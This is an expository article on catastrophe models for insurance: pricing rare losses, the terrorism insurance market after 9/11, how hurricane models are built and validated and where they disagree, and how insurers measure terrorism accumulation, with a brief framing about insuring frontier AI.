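# Catastrophe models for perils without loss history: terrorism insurance after 9/11 and the prospects for frontier AI

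## How insurers price rare disasters, and what 9/11 exposed

A catastrophe model simulates many possible disasters on a computer and estimates the insured loss from each. Insurers began using these models for hurricanes and earthquakes in the early 1990s. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, modeling firms adapted them to terrorism. American insurers had almost no loss history for this peril (cause of insured loss), so their record of past claims was too short to base prices on. The modeling firms relied instead on expert judgment, lists of earlier attacks and game theory.

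Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, raises the same difficulty. Large losses are conceivable, but past claims are little help in estimating how often they will occur. Some writers still hope insurers could make the technology safer by charging careless developers more. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025), whose author works for a company that underwrites AI risks, lists premiums based on each customer's own risk among the tools insurers can use to reduce harm. This approach depends on someone being able to price the risk, as insurers have already tried to do for terrorism.

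### Pricing from past claims

Insurers ordinarily set prices using past claims. In car insurance, for example, accidents are common, so an insurer with many drivers can estimate next year's total cost from the number of claims last year and their average cost, adjusted for inflation. The NAIC's *Catastrophe Modeling Primer* (2024), a guide from the association of US state insurance regulators, explains that this method requires enough data and a past that reliably predicts future claims.

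Hurricanes meet neither condition well. A given stretch of coast may go decades without a severe storm, and by the time one arrives, the buildings and building codes have changed. The claims also arrive together. A thousand insured homes scattered around Florida may pose little risk to an insurer, but a thousand on the coast of Miami-Dade County can be too many because one storm can damage them together. Insurers use the term "accumulation" for this concentration of insured value exposed to a single event.

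Before catastrophe models, insurers priced rare disasters using short claims records and rules of thumb. One rule, described in The Actuary's *Insights*, was to double the largest historical loss. The rule failed in 1992, when Hurricane Andrew caused insured losses of about $16 billion. According to the American Academy of Actuaries' *Uses of Catastrophe Model Output* (2018), nine insurers became insolvent, and actuaries came to accept that five to 25 years of catastrophe claims were not enough to set prices.

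### A catalog of three events

The Academy gives a simple formula for the price of catastrophe cover:

premium = average annual loss + expenses + risk load

The average annual loss is what the insurer would pay per year, averaged over a very long time. A catastrophe model computes it from an event catalog, a list of simulated disasters, each with a yearly rate and a loss. Real catalogs hold many thousands of events, but the three in the invented catalog below are enough to show how all the usual numbers are calculated.

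| Event | Yearly rate | Insured loss | Rate × loss | Chance per year of an event at least this large | Return period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | $50 million | $1 million | 3.1% | about 32 years |
| B | 0.01 | $200 million | $2 million | 1.2% | about 84 years |
| C | 0.002 | $1 billion | $2 million | 0.2% | about 500 years |

The fourth column adds up to $5 million, the average annual loss. Most insurers would never see event C in a working lifetime, but it contributes as much to that total as event B.

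The fifth column is the sum of the rates of all events of that size or larger. For $50 million the sum is 0.032, and if events occur independently, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−0.032), or 3.1%. The exceedance probability curve shows, for each size of loss, the chance of a loss at least that large in a year. Modelers draw one version for the largest single event of the year and another for the year's total losses. The table uses the single-event version.

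The return period is one divided by the yearly chance, and the NAIC warns that it is easy to misread. A loss with an 84-year return period has a little under a two-in-three chance of occurring at all in 84 years, and it could occur in two consecutive years. Insurers also start from a probability and use the curve to find the loss. The 1-in-250-year loss has a 0.4% chance each year, and on this catalog it is $200 million. An insurer that arranges only enough funds to survive that loss has made no provision for event C.

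The same catalog shows the problem with relying on a claims record. Suppose that these three rates are the true ones and that an insurer has kept perfect records for 25 years. There is a 45% chance that the records contain no catastrophe, and a 95% chance that they contain no event C. Without an event C, the insurer would estimate an average cost of $3 million a year from its records, which is two fifths too low. If event C happened once, the estimate would be at least $40 million a year, or at least eight times the true cost. The insurer cannot tell from the records alone whether its estimate is too high or too low.

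That leaves the risk load, the part of the premium that compensates the insurer for holding capital against bad years and for uncertainty in the loss estimate. Actuaries often tie it to the standard deviation of the yearly loss, a measure of how widely losses vary from year to year. In the three-event catalog, the standard deviation is about $49.5 million, ten times the average. Reinsurers, which insure insurers, once commonly set prices from the average annual loss plus a percentage of the standard deviation, such as 20%, according to *Spreadsheets to Analytics* (2020), training material from the modeling firm Verisk. In this example, 20% adds $9.9 million. If expenses take 27% of the premium, the share the Academy chose for its worked examples, the final price is about $20.4 million for an expected loss of $5 million.

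The expected loss can thus make up less than half of the price of insuring against rare disasters. The price also depends heavily on the least understood event. No claims record could settle whether the rate of event C is 0.002 or 0.004, but using the higher rate raises the average annual loss by 40%, to $7 million.

### Price level and price differentiation

A catastrophe model can change premiums in two ways. It can change the price level, which is what a whole class of customers pays for cover against a peril, or price differentiation, which is how much one customer pays compared with another because their risks differ. The American Academy of Actuaries treats these as separate tasks, and its Florida examples, which use an imaginary set of policies, show both. Statewide, the modeled hurricane loss is $2.64 a year for each $1,000 of cover on a building, and this figure drives the price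 level. Within the state, the loss ranges from $13.82 in Monroe County, which includes the Florida Keys, to $0.25 in Duval County in the north-east. Cover for the same $207,500 home costs $11,788 in Monroe County and $210 in Duval County.

A model must have the frequency of disasters right to set the overall level of premiums, but it needs only the ratios between customers' expected losses to differentiate among them. If every rate in the three-event catalog were half the true one, all customers would pay too little, yet a customer with twice its neighbor's expected loss would still be rated as twice the risk. A model can therefore be poor evidence for the level and still decent evidence for who should pay more. It can also get the total about right when its division among customers is guesswork.

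Insurance premiums reward protection only if insurers charge less for protected homes. In the Academy's example, storm shutters lower a Monroe County home's expected hurricane loss from $2,872 to $2,479 a year, or 13.7%, and an insurer can pass that on as a discount. Raising everyone's premiums without such a discount gives owners no reason to buy shutters rather than less insurance. But the same percentage discount is worth more when the premium is higher. If the whole premium fell by 13.7%, the Monroe County owner would save about $1,600 a year, whereas the same discount on a $210 premium would save $29, which would persuade few people to install shutters.

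### Terrorism cover before 2001

Terrorism cover in the United States had no separate price before September 2001. Ordinary commercial policies included it, sometimes by naming terrorism but more often because they didn't exclude it. Cover for a peril that a policy neither names nor excludes is called silent cover. Kunreuther and Pauly, in *Terrorism Losses and All Perils Insurance*, trace it to the 1930s, when property insurers moved from policies that listed the covered causes of loss to policies that covered every cause except those listed as exclusions. The exclusions typically included war, flood and earthquake but not terrorism, for which insurers charged next to nothing and set aside no reserves.

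Insurers had warnings before 9/11. Kunreuther and Pauly put the insured loss from the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, which killed six people, at $725 million, while the Insurance Information Institute, a trade body, gave Insurance Journal (2001) a figure of $510 million. A bomb near London's NatWest Tower in the same year cost $900 million, the largest insured terrorism loss up to then, according to Lynch in *Twenty-Five Years After 9/11*. Private insurers elsewhere had already stopped covering terrorism, in South Africa and Northern Ireland in the 1970s. When they pulled back in Britain after the London bombs, a government-backed pool took over much of the risk.

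Kunreuther and Pauly consider one possible defense of American insurers for continuing this practice. An insurer might price known causes of loss individually, then add a small amount for all unidentified causes, based on what such causes had cost over, say, the past ten years. As long as that cost stayed near zero, the insurer had no reason to pay for a study of every conceivable disaster. But Kunreuther and Pauly know of no evidence that insurers reasoned this way. They prefer a behavioral explanation, in which people ignore a risk while they think its probability is below some threshold, then react strongly once it has happened. Insurers demanded good data for every other peril and charged extra where data were poor, but they had in effect set the probability of a large terrorist loss at zero.

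What happened after September 11 fits the behavioral account but does not quite prove it, because a careful insurer would also have learned a great deal that day about how large and how correlated such losses could be, and would also have raised its price. The evidence for neglect is insurers' own testimony. Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company and the owner of the reinsurer General Re, took a charge of $2.275 billion, which Buffett called a guess. In a letter that Insurance Journal (2001) printed, he told shareholders that the company had not priced for "manmade mega-cats" and had been "foolish in not doing so".

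### The loss

Published figures for the insured loss from September 11 range from $23 billion to about $50 billion, mainly because they cover different losses and were made at different dates. The most reliable is probably in Senate testimony by the president of the Insurance Information Institute. *Reauthorizing TRIA* (Hartwig 2013) reports that insurers eventually paid about $32.5 billion in claims, or $42.1 billion in 2012 dollars. That total excludes a settlement of up to $657.5 million, announced in 2010, with workers whose health suffered in the rescue and cleanup. The familiar figure of $40 billion comes from an estimate the institute made one year after the attacks, when many claims were still open. WorkCompCentral breaks it down into $37.5 billion for non-life insurers and $2.7 billion for life insurers. The $23 billion figure, which ProgramBusiness reproduces, covers only property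 losses, in 2009 dollars.

Property damage was a minority of the loss. Of the $40.2 billion in the one-year estimate reported by EHS Today, $11 billion was for interrupted business and $10 billion for liability, compared with $3.5 billion for the twin towers themselves. Workers' compensation, life, disability and aviation insurers also paid claims from the attacks. An insurer that carefully tracked its total property exposure in lower Manhattan could still have missed most of its potential loss there, because that loss fell under policies written by other departments.

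The attacks also showed that what counts as an "event" is partly a legal question. The leaseholder of the towers had $3.55 billion of cover from 22 insurers, but the parties had not settled the final wording. Two planes had hit two buildings in one coordinated attack, and counting this as two events instead of one would double the maximum payout. After years of lawsuits, Lynch writes, the leaseholder received $4.55 billion.

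### The withdrawal

Reinsurers were the first to withdraw from terrorism coverage. They expected to bear about two thirds of the 9/11 loss, their contracts didn't need regulators' approval, and a large share of them came up for renewal at the start of January 2002. By late February, little new reinsurance covered terrorism, according to *Terrorism Insurance* (Hillman 2002), testimony for the General Accounting Office, the audit office of Congress.

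Primary insurers, which sell directly to businesses, then held a risk they could no longer pass on, and they needed state regulators' permission to drop it. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for the industry, filed an exclusion in every state, and 45 states had approved it by February 22, 2002. Once an attack caused $25 million in losses or 50 serious casualties, the policy paid nothing at all. Related attacks within 72 hours counted as one. Nuclear, biological and chemical attacks were excluded however small the losses.

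Insurers could not withdraw from terrorism risk completely. The five states still without the exclusion made up more than 35% of the commercial market. Nearly every state required workers' compensation to cover injuries regardless of cause, and about 30 required fire policies to cover fires however they started. Insurers therefore still carried a large amount of terrorism risk, with less reinsurance and no accepted way to measure that risk.

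Hillman attributes the reinsurers' retreat to the money they had just lost and the difficulty of pricing the next attack. A model could have helped only with pricing, because it supplies estimates and cannot replace lost capital. Insurers stressed the pricing problem, telling the General Accounting Office that neither the frequency nor the size of future attacks could be known. Some research supports this emphasis. Kunreuther and Pauly cite calculations by Cummins, Doherty and Lo that American property and liability insurers could absorb a $40 billion loss with minimal disruption, though a $100 billion loss would bankrupt about 60 of them. Although capital was short, the industry could therefore have paid for a second attack on the scale of September 11, but it did not know whether to expect one or something much worse.

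### Prices without an estimate

Commercial insurance became more expensive after the attacks. Hartwig puts the average increase at renewal in the last quarter of 2001 at nearly 30%, but prices had begun to rise before September, so the attacks explain only part of it. Prices rose far more where terrorism cover was quoted separately. Walter Knorr, Chicago's chief financial officer, gave the Senate an example six weeks after the attacks (Knorr 2001, *Prepared Statement of Walter K. Knorr*). Before September 11, the city paid $125,000 a year for $750 million of war-and-terrorism liability cover at O'Hare and Midway airports. The insurer canceled that policy, and a new one would cost $6.95 million for $150 million of cover. The price per $1,000 of cover had risen from about 17 cents to $46.33.

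If an attack would use up the whole cover and the premium paid only for expected loss, the old price implies one such attack every 6,000 years and the new price one every 22 years. These figures are rough, because part of any premium goes to expenses and risk load. They also exaggerate the jump somewhat, because the first $150 million of cover is more likely to pay out than the last. Even so, nothing learned in six weeks could plausibly explain a 278-fold increase. The old price was not based on any estimate of the risk, and the new one mostly reflected the insurer's reluctance to sell.

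An insurer offered officials at San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge, an equally famous target, $90 million of terrorism cover for $550,000 a year, or about $6 for each $1,000, provided that they also bought an expensive property policy from the same company, the San Diego Tribune (2002) reported. They declined. The two quotations are not strictly comparable, because one was for property cover on a bridge and the other for liability cover at an airport, but the sevenfold gap between them suggests that sellers had no common estimate of the risk to start from.

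In November 2002 Congress created a federal backstop that would pay part of the insured losses from a large attack. In return, insurers had to offer terrorism cover to their commercial customers. The law let insurers set the premiums, so they had to price a risk that many had just called impossible to price.

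## How natural-catastrophe models are built and tested

The firms that sold terrorism models after 2001 had learned catastrophe modeling on hurricanes and earthquakes. AIR Worldwide had modeled natural disasters for 15 years when its clients asked for help estimating their World Trade Center losses, according to Claims Journal's *Industry Reports Progress on Terrorism Risk Modeling But Challenges Remain*. Its analysts applied a set of attack scenarios to the database of insured property they already kept for storms. How much to trust a terrorism model therefore depends partly on how well natural-catastrophe models work and on which of their parts could be reused for terrorism.

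A hurricane model has four modules. The event catalog lists simulated storms and their yearly rates. The vulnerability function converts the wind speed at a building into the share of its value lost. Exposure data describe the insured properties and their locations, and the financial terms determine how much of the damage the insurer pays. *Model Uncertainty and the Pricing of Hurricane Risk in Florida* (Heitfield 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, treats exposure data as an input to the other three modules, but errors in it affect the estimated loss as directly as errors in the others.

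### One storm and one house

The invented example below follows one simulated hurricane to one house. The storm occurs once in a catalog of 50,000 simulated years, so its yearly rate is 0.00002.

| Module | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Event catalog | Landfall point, central pressure, size, speed and direction of the storm | 115 mph wind at the house |
| Vulnerability function | 115 mph wind, masonry walls, built in 1985 | 12% of the building's value lost |
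| Exposure data | Rebuilding cost of $500,000 | $60,000 of damage |
| Financial terms | $10,000 deductible, $500,000 limit | $50,000 payment by the insurer |

The loss from this storm, multiplied by the storm's annual rate, adds $1 to the house's average annual loss. The computer repeats the calculation for every storm in the catalog and every building in the insurer's portfolio.

The event catalog's rates contain errors because nobody knows exactly how often such a storm occurs. Its wind estimates also contain errors, because the public storm database holds only tracks and broad measures of intensity. Each firm therefore works out local winds with its own terrain data and engineering formulas. A small error in wind speed produces a larger error in estimated damage, because damage rises much faster than wind speed. If the wind at this house were 10% stronger, damage might rise from 12% to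 22% of the house's value, and the insurer's payment would double to $100,000.

Firms derive vulnerability functions from past claims, engineering studies and expert judgment, and Heitfield found that the mix varies widely between firms. The function gives average damage, but one house may lose its roof while a house of the same design next door loses a few tiles.

Exposure data come from the insurer's records, and a modeling firm usually can't tell when those records are wrong. If they value this house at $400,000, the modeled payment falls to $38,000, which is 24% too low.

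The financial module applies the deductible and limit to each building, then applies the reinsurance terms to the insurer's total loss. The calculation depends on how damage varies between buildings, as well as on the average. Suppose half of all houses like this one had no damage and the other half lost 24% of their value. The average loss would still be 12%, but the insurer would pay an average of $55,000 per house, because the deductible would reduce payments only on the damaged houses. If the storm costs the insurer $300 million and a reinsurance contract covers losses between $100 million and $250 million, reinsurers pay $150 million and the insurer keeps $150 million.

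Mistakes at this last stage come from disputed policy wording and from costs that appear only after large disasters, such as the jump in builders' prices that modelers call demand surge. The Texas Windstorm Insurance Association is the insurer of last resort for the Texas coast, and its *Estimated Aggregate Annual Losses* (2026) recommends adding 15% to the modeled losses to cover the cost of handling claims.

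### From 86 years of storms to 2,000

PropertyCasualty360 (2012) reports that in the mid-1980s Karen Clark's job at the insurer Commercial Union was to find out how much the company could lose in a very bad year. In *A Formal Approach to Catastrophe Risk Assessment and Management*, Clark (1986) explained why insurers could not work this out from past losses. The San Francisco earthquake of 1906 caused losses of $364 million, or $4.5 billion in 1985 dollars, but some estimates put the cost of a repeat above $30 billion because the city had grown.

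Clark therefore simulated storms and applied them to present-day property. She had weather records from 1900 to 1985, when 113 hurricanes came ashore in the United States. For each simulated year, her program drew the number of landfalls from a probability distribution fitted to the yearly counts, then chose a place on the coast for each storm. She had smoothed the historical counts along the coast, because a stretch with no recorded hurricane might still be hit. Next the program drew the storm's central pressure, the radius of its strongest winds, its forward speed and its direction of travel from distributions fitted to past storms on that part of the coast. Meteorologists had set upper and lower bounds for these values, and the program redrew any value outside them. It then used standard formulas to calculate wind speeds for each ZIP code and damage factors to convert those speeds into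 dollar losses.

Clark simulated 2,000 such years. For a hypothetical insurer with $7.17 billion of insured property, the average annual loss was $9 million and the 1-in-100-year loss was $118 million.

There is a reasonable defense for simulating 2,000 years of storms from 86 years of records. Each simulated storm combines features that meteorologists had measured in real ones, and physics ties those features to the wind. Other things being equal, the square of the wind speed rises in proportion to the pressure difference between the storm's center and its surroundings. Scientists can also measure how storms weaken over land. A pressure reading from 1926 is still informative about hurricanes, unlike a damage bill from that year, which is almost useless. Clark assumed that the distributions stay constant over time. Climate change has made that assumption less safe, and some firms now give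 older storms less weight.

Simulating more years removes the random noise that comes from simulating too few, but it does not improve the estimates of the rates used in the simulation. With 113 landfalls on record, the national rate has a standard error of about 10%, however many years are simulated. For one stretch of coast, Clark had only seven storms from which to estimate how intense future ones could be, even after pooling data from 400 nautical miles of shore.

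Later modelers added more physics. Three modelers at the firm Impact Forecasting write in *The evolving face of cat models* (Bermuda:Re+ILS) that the first European windstorm models, in the mid-1990s, used only statistical sampling to turn 30 to 50 years of records into tens of thousands of simulated years. Modelers then borrowed weather-forecasting programs, which can produce up to 50 physically plausible versions of each real storm. But these versions all start from storms that happened, so they reveal little about rarer kinds of weather. Simulations of the global climate can generate unfamiliar storms, and entire seasons in which several arrive close together. Their grid of about 200 kilometers is too coarse for estimating damage, so modelers refine the output and calibrate it against recorded gusts.

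### Hurricane Andrew and the modeling firms

Clark founded AIR in 1987, and a second firm, RMS, grew out of Stanford University soon afterwards. Insurers had made money through the 1980s, when there were few catastrophes, and needed persuading. "We had to spend months explaining how the models worked," Clark recalled in Bermuda:Re+ILS's *Karen Clark*.

When Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in August 1992, AIR told clients within hours that insured losses could exceed $13 billion, which many underwriters thought was far too high. The final loss was about $16 billion. Over the next few years, insurers and reinsurers widely adopted the models.

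Hurricane Andrew tested only part of the model. AIR began its estimate with a storm whose track and strength were already known, so the result supported its damage factors and property data. The estimate could not show whether the catalog had the right frequency for such storms, and an annual premium depends on that frequency.

Estimates for a known storm can also be badly wrong, as they were for Hurricane Katrina in 2005. The modeling firms' first estimates were at most about $25 billion, but insurers eventually paid about $41 billion. The models in use captured little of the effect of the levee failures in New Orleans, evacuated owners' inability to look after their buildings, and rising repair costs. Some current versions account for these effects, and the Texas association's definition of demand surge now covers failures of containment, evacuations and local economic slumps. Modelers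 added such effects after seeing them happen, so models of perils with fewer past disasters may omit important effects.

### Testing a model that predicts centuries

In 1986, Clark described the main problem with testing a model. Its output is a long-run distribution of losses, and nobody has thousands of years of real losses to compare it with. She proposed testing the model's parts instead, by comparing simulated storms with recorded ones and modeled damage with claims from actual storms. The claims comparison was harder because insurers rarely had good enough records of the property in a storm's path.

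In practice, early users relied on weaker checks. Pielke, Dowton and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Catastrophe Models Using a Normalized Historical Record*, list four that the rating agency Moody's described in 1997: examining the historical input data, varying the parameters to see how the results change, comparing the models with one another and examining the modelers' résumés. A model could do well on all four and still be wrong about losses. Pielke and his coauthors suggested estimating the losses that past hurricanes would cause to today's property and comparing the models' results with those estimates.

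Florida went furthest in making the checks official. In 1995 its legislature created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology, and residential insurers there may support a rate request only with a model that the commission has accepted. The commission's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025) sets out the procedure. Modeling firms submit evidence on six groups of standards: general matters, meteorology, statistics, vulnerability, actuarial calculations and software. Among other things, they must show how well the model reproduces losses from known hurricanes. A team of outside specialists visits each firm, and the commission discusses trade secrets in closed meetings. The commission revises the standards every two years.

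The review is demanding, but an accepted model's estimates may still be wrong. The commission defines an "accurate" model as one that meets its standards, and adds that accuracy can't require an exact match with known facts. Several models can pass and still give different estimates. The commission also has trouble keeping its own experts. In November 2025, five of its 12 seats were vacant, including those for meteorology and statistics, although the visiting team had specialists in both.

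### How far accepted models disagree

Heitfield compared estimates of expected hurricane loss per dollar of insured home value in 560 ZIP codes from the seven models that Florida had accepted for use in 2021. In the average ZIP code, the standard deviation of the seven estimates was 31% of their mean. For ZIP codes in the riskiest quarter of the state, the lowest estimate was similar to the average estimate for the next-riskiest quarter. All seven firms had started from the same federal storm records, so Heitfield attributes the differences mainly to the modelers' assumptions and judgments.

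Some of the disagreement is about the relative risk of different places. In a few models, losses rose steeply from north to south, or from inland areas to the coast, while in others they rose much more gradually. Hurricane modelers therefore disagree about how much prices should vary by location, as well as about the overall price level.

The Texas Windstorm Insurance Association provides a more recent comparison. Each year it runs its whole portfolio through four commercial models. The 2026 results cover hurricanes and severe thunderstorms for $152 billion of insured property. The figures below use long-term storm rates.

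| Model | Average annual loss | 1-in-100-year loss | Change in average annual loss from previous run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verisk | $465 million | $7.7 billion | +20.2% |
| RMS | $374 million | $6.3 billion | +3.7% |
| Impact Forecasting | $323 million | $5.4 billion | +9.4% |
| Cotality | $296 million | $5.4 billion | +0.4% |

The highest estimate of average annual loss is 57% above the lowest, up from 31% a year earlier. The association's insured values had grown by 12%, which pushed up every estimate. Only Impact Forecasting's model version had not changed, so the 9.4% rise in its estimate is a rough guide to the effect of growth alone. Verisk's new version raised the association's modeled losses well beyond that, and the new versions from RMS and Cotality lowered them. One portfolio over one year is weak evidence of a trend, but the firms' estimates are not obviously converging 40 years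 after Clark's paper.

Users cope by blending the results of several models. The Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund's *2026 Ratemaking Formula Report* (2026) sets the price of the reinsurance that the state provides to home insurers. To calculate the total, the fund ranks six accepted models by expected loss. It gives the lowest and highest models a weight of 5% each, the second-lowest and second-highest 15% each, and the middle two 30% each. To divide that total among territories and types of building, it uses four of the models with equal weights. Blending limits the influence of any one firm's mistakes, but it can't correct a mistake that all the firms make.

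Disagreement between the models appears to raise premiums. Heitfield found that premiums were higher in ZIP codes where the models differed more, even after allowing for expected loss, house prices and other differences. If the models had disagreed 10% less in 2021, a typical Florida homeowner would have paid $50 to $90 less a year. Insurers may charge extra when they don't know which estimate to believe, or they may pick a high one to justify a rate increase to the regulator. Heitfield could not separate the two explanations. If the first is right, better models could lower premiums even if expected losses stayed the same, because part of the risk load covers uncertainty about the estimate.

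### Revisions and their critics

Estimates also change from one version of a model to the next. In 2011 RMS released a hurricane model that included new research on how storms decay over land. Insurance Journal reported that the model raised expected losses for Florida as a whole by only 6.5%, but lowered estimated risk in some coastal areas, such as Miami-Dade, and raised it inland around Orlando. A member of the state commission told the publication that it was "a very sound model" but warned of "a big change" from the year before.

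RMS had caused a bigger argument in 2006, when it began basing its rates on a forecast of hurricane activity over the next few years instead of the long-term average. The forecast relied on expert elicitation, a structured way of obtaining probabilities from specialists. Pielke, a political scientist at the University of Colorado, called on RMS to drop the practice (Pielke 2010). He considered the science weak and saw at least the appearance of a conflict of interest, since some of the firm's clients gain when forecasts put risk above the historical average. Clark had by then started another company, which reviewed short-term forecasts across the industry and found that they had predicted far more loss than occurred. It concluded that the forecasts "do not have sufficient credibility" for pricing (quoted in Pielke 2010).

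A few quiet years are weak evidence that the forecasts were too high. Hurricane losses are so uneven that most years fall below the average, so even a correct forecast would seem too high over most short periods. For the same reason, nobody could have confirmed the forecasts either. The forecasts remain in use as an option, and in the Texas figures for 2026 they raise the average annual loss by 6% to 10%, much less than the gap between firms.

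In *The Prediction Racket*, Pielke's former doctoral student Jessica Weinkle (2013) argued that Florida officials turned to the models in rate decisions to reduce uncertainty about future losses, and in the process found ever more risk. Pielke (2012) reported her finding that the estimated chance of a Category 5 hurricane hitting Florida had doubled between filings in several models. Only two such storms had struck the state since 1900, too few to rule out either the old estimate or the new one. Event C in the previous section's invented catalog posed the same problem.

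Weinkle and Pielke (2017), in *The Truthiness about Hurricane Catastrophe Models*, criticized the idea that insurance prices should reflect the "true" risk. That idea assumes that scientists can measure the risk accurately and that their measurement should determine what people pay. Political disputes about who bears the cost then become technical disputes about the models. Dusseau, Zobel and Schwalm (2026), in *Validation and Comparison of U.S. Loss Estimates from Catastrophe Flood Models*, recount that the 95% confidence bands of five models for Florida's 1-in-100-year hurricane loss together ran from $33 billion to $192 billion. That range includes the uncertainty within each model as well as the disagreement among them, so the models' central estimates differ by less than the full range.

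Modelers reply that estimates change because science progresses. In *The Dynamic Nature of Science in Catastrophe Modeling*, Guin (2009), a modeler at AIR (now part of Verisk), warned against treating every new paper as settled truth and argued that firms have to decide how much weight to give emerging research before scientists reach a consensus. This explains the revisions well enough, but it concedes much of the critics' point, because each firm's judgment then affects what homeowners pay. Clark argued more persuasively in 1986 that insurers must set prices and buy reinsurance anyway, and have no better way to estimate losses.

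The Texas Windstorm Insurance Association's *Residential Property Rate Level Review* (2026) calculated that rates on the Texas coast should fall by 13% if actuaries estimate hurricane losses from the industry's past losses, and by 6% if they use the four models. The models therefore imply premiums about 8% higher than the loss record does. Hurricane losses make up only part of the rate, so the two loss estimates differ by more than 8%. Because hurricanes have a loss record, actuaries can compare the two estimates and investigate why they differ.

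### What a terrorism model would lack

A terrorism modeler could keep the exposure data and most of the financial module, and could rebuild the vulnerability function for explosions instead of wind. The event catalog was the difficult part. Hurricane modelers can fill the gaps between recorded storms because physical laws limit what a storm can do and link its pressure to its wind speed, but no comparable law determines how many people will plan an attack next year, or where.

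The hurricane record is also long enough to limit how much modelers can disagree. It includes more than a hundred landfalls, so two modelers may differ over Category 5 storms but cannot plausibly differ tenfold over how often hurricanes reach the United States. In 2002, American insurers had a handful of costly terrorist attacks to work from, and September 11 had cost many times more than any of the others.

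If every homeowner in the Florida Keys puts up storm shutters, damage falls but hurricanes arrive as often as before, so a modeler can change the vulnerability function and leave the event catalog alone. Terrorists, however, may respond to guards and barriers at one office tower by attacking the tower across the street.

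## Estimating the damage from an attack and the concentration of insured value

An insurer can use blast engineering and its own records to estimate what an attack at a particular address would cost, without knowing how likely the attack is. *Terrorism Threats and the Insurance Market* (Ulrich 2006), testimony to Congress on behalf of the modeling firm RMS, described insurers using terrorism models in three steps. They first measured how much they had insured close together and then estimated their losses from chosen attacks, neither of which requires probabilities. They considered the likelihood of an attack last.

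### Finding the clusters

Most of the damage on September 11 fell on a site of about 16 acres, according to RMS's *Quantifying U.S. Terrorism Risk*, a white paper from around 2013. Hurricane Katrina, by contrast, damaged property across several states. An insurer can limit its hurricane losses by spreading its policies along the coast, but to limit its losses from a bomb, it has to know what it has insured within a few hundred meters of any point.

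Accumulation analysis supplies that figure. The software draws circles on a map of the insurer's policies and adds up the cover inside each one, after deductibles and limits. *Assessing the Nature and Role of Terrorism Risk Models in the Insurance Sector* (Mitchell and Silke, 2023) compares the technical documents of the three main models and reports that the most common circle has a radius of 250 meters. The three are the RMS model, Verisk's Touchstone, which contains the model AIR developed, and Sunstone, owned by the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter. Mitchell works for Guy Carpenter, but the paper criticizes Sunstone's damage estimates more than those of the other two models.

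The RMS software covers the map with a fixed grid of circles that don't overlap, which leaves gaps between them. If the circles sit on a square grid and each one touches its neighbors, the gaps make up more than a fifth of the area. Suppose an insurer covers two towers 100 meters apart for $300 million each. The towers may lie in separate circles, or one or both may lie in a gap. In either case, no circle's total would include the full $600 million that one bomb could reach.

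Touchstone and Sunstone start from the buildings instead. They draw a circle around each insured building, find where these circles overlap, and place new circles at the midpoints, choosing the positions that capture the most value. The two towers would then appear as one accumulation of $600 million. *The AIR Model for Terrorism*, a 2021 brochure from AIR Worldwide, notes that this search doesn't have to begin at a famous landmark or a grid point. It can therefore find a cluster of ordinary offices that nobody had thought of as a target. A grid is enough to show roughly where value is concentrated, but an insurer that wants to enforce a limit needs the building-based search.

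Either method is only as reliable as the list of policies it starts from. Ulrich urged insurers to include every line of business in that list, not only property.

### From a chosen attack to a loss

The total inside a circle is the most the insurer could lose there, but most attacks would destroy only part of it. Scenario analysis estimates how much. The user chooses a type of attack and a place, and the model calculates the damage to every insured building nearby. This calculation works like the vulnerability function of a hurricane model, except that damage depends mainly on distance from the explosion instead of wind speed.

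The simplest damage models draw rings around the explosion and assume that property in each ring loses a fixed share of its value. The U.S. Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026), an annual survey of insurers, prescribes a total loss within 100 meters, a 50% loss between 100 and 300 meters, and a 25% loss between 300 and 500 meters. A $200 million building would therefore lose $100 million at 299 meters and $50 million at 301 meters. This sudden drop is unrealistic, and it means that a small error in a building's recorded location can greatly change the estimated loss.

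Commercial models differ in how far they go beyond distance. The table summarizes Mitchell and Silke's comparison for bomb damage to property.

| Model | How it finds accumulations | What it adjusts for besides distance |
|---|---|---|
| RMS | Fixed grid of circles | Building height, age, construction and use; possible collapse |
| Touchstone | Circles centered on clusters | Floor, construction and use; density of the surrounding streets |
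| Sunstone | Circles centered on clusters | Nothing |

These adjustments matter because buildings reflect a blast, channel it along streets and shelter whatever stands behind them. AIR's engineers simulated these effects in three dimensions and produced separate damage curves for five levels of urban density. Their model divides each building into small cells and adds up the damage, so it can estimate the loss for each floor, with lower floors generally suffering more damage. The precision of these estimates depends on what the insurer knows about the buildings it covers. When the height or construction type is missing, Touchstone, and to a lesser extent RMS, fills it in from averages for the area.

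Sunstone would estimate the same loss for a steel tower and a brick warehouse of equal value at the same distance. In exchange, it can simulate a wide range of attacks almost anywhere in the world. For places without a detailed model, AIR also lets users set their own damage shares for each ring.

Besides property damage, the models estimate deaths and injuries, which determine workers' compensation claims, and the cost of interrupted business. Businesses in undamaged buildings can lose income too, because police may close the streets around them. The models omit some effects. Mitchell and Silke found that in all three, the fire from a simulated arson attack never spreads beyond its immediate target.

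### Limits that need no probability

Ulrich gave Congress two examples of the rules an insurer might set. It might allow no more than $500 million of exposure, across all lines of business, within 400 meters of any point. It might also limit its exposure so that a benchmark bomb, placed anywhere in the United States, would cost it no more than $100 million. The amounts would vary with the size of the company.

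The invented insurer below applies both rules. It already covers buildings A, B and C, which stand along one street, and the owner of building D asks for $90 million of cover. Suppose the benchmark bomb destroys 40% of the value of a building within 100 meters, 10% between 100 and 300 meters, and 2% between 300 and 500 meters. The insurer would lose most if the bomb went off next to B, whether or not it covers D.

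| Building | Position along the street | Cover | Distance from B | Share lost | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 m | $150 million | 250 m | 10% | $15 million |
| B | 250 m | $120 million | 0 m | 40% | $48 million |
| C | 500 m | $130 million | 250 m | 10% | $13 million |
| D (applicant) | 300 m | $90 million | 50 m | 40% | $36 million |

Without D, the insurer has $400 million exposed and would lose $76 million to the benchmark bomb. Adding D raises the exposure to $490 million, which is still within the first limit, and the loss to $112 million, which exceeds the second. The insurer can refuse D or offer $60 million of cover instead of $90 million, which would bring the benchmark loss to exactly $100 million.

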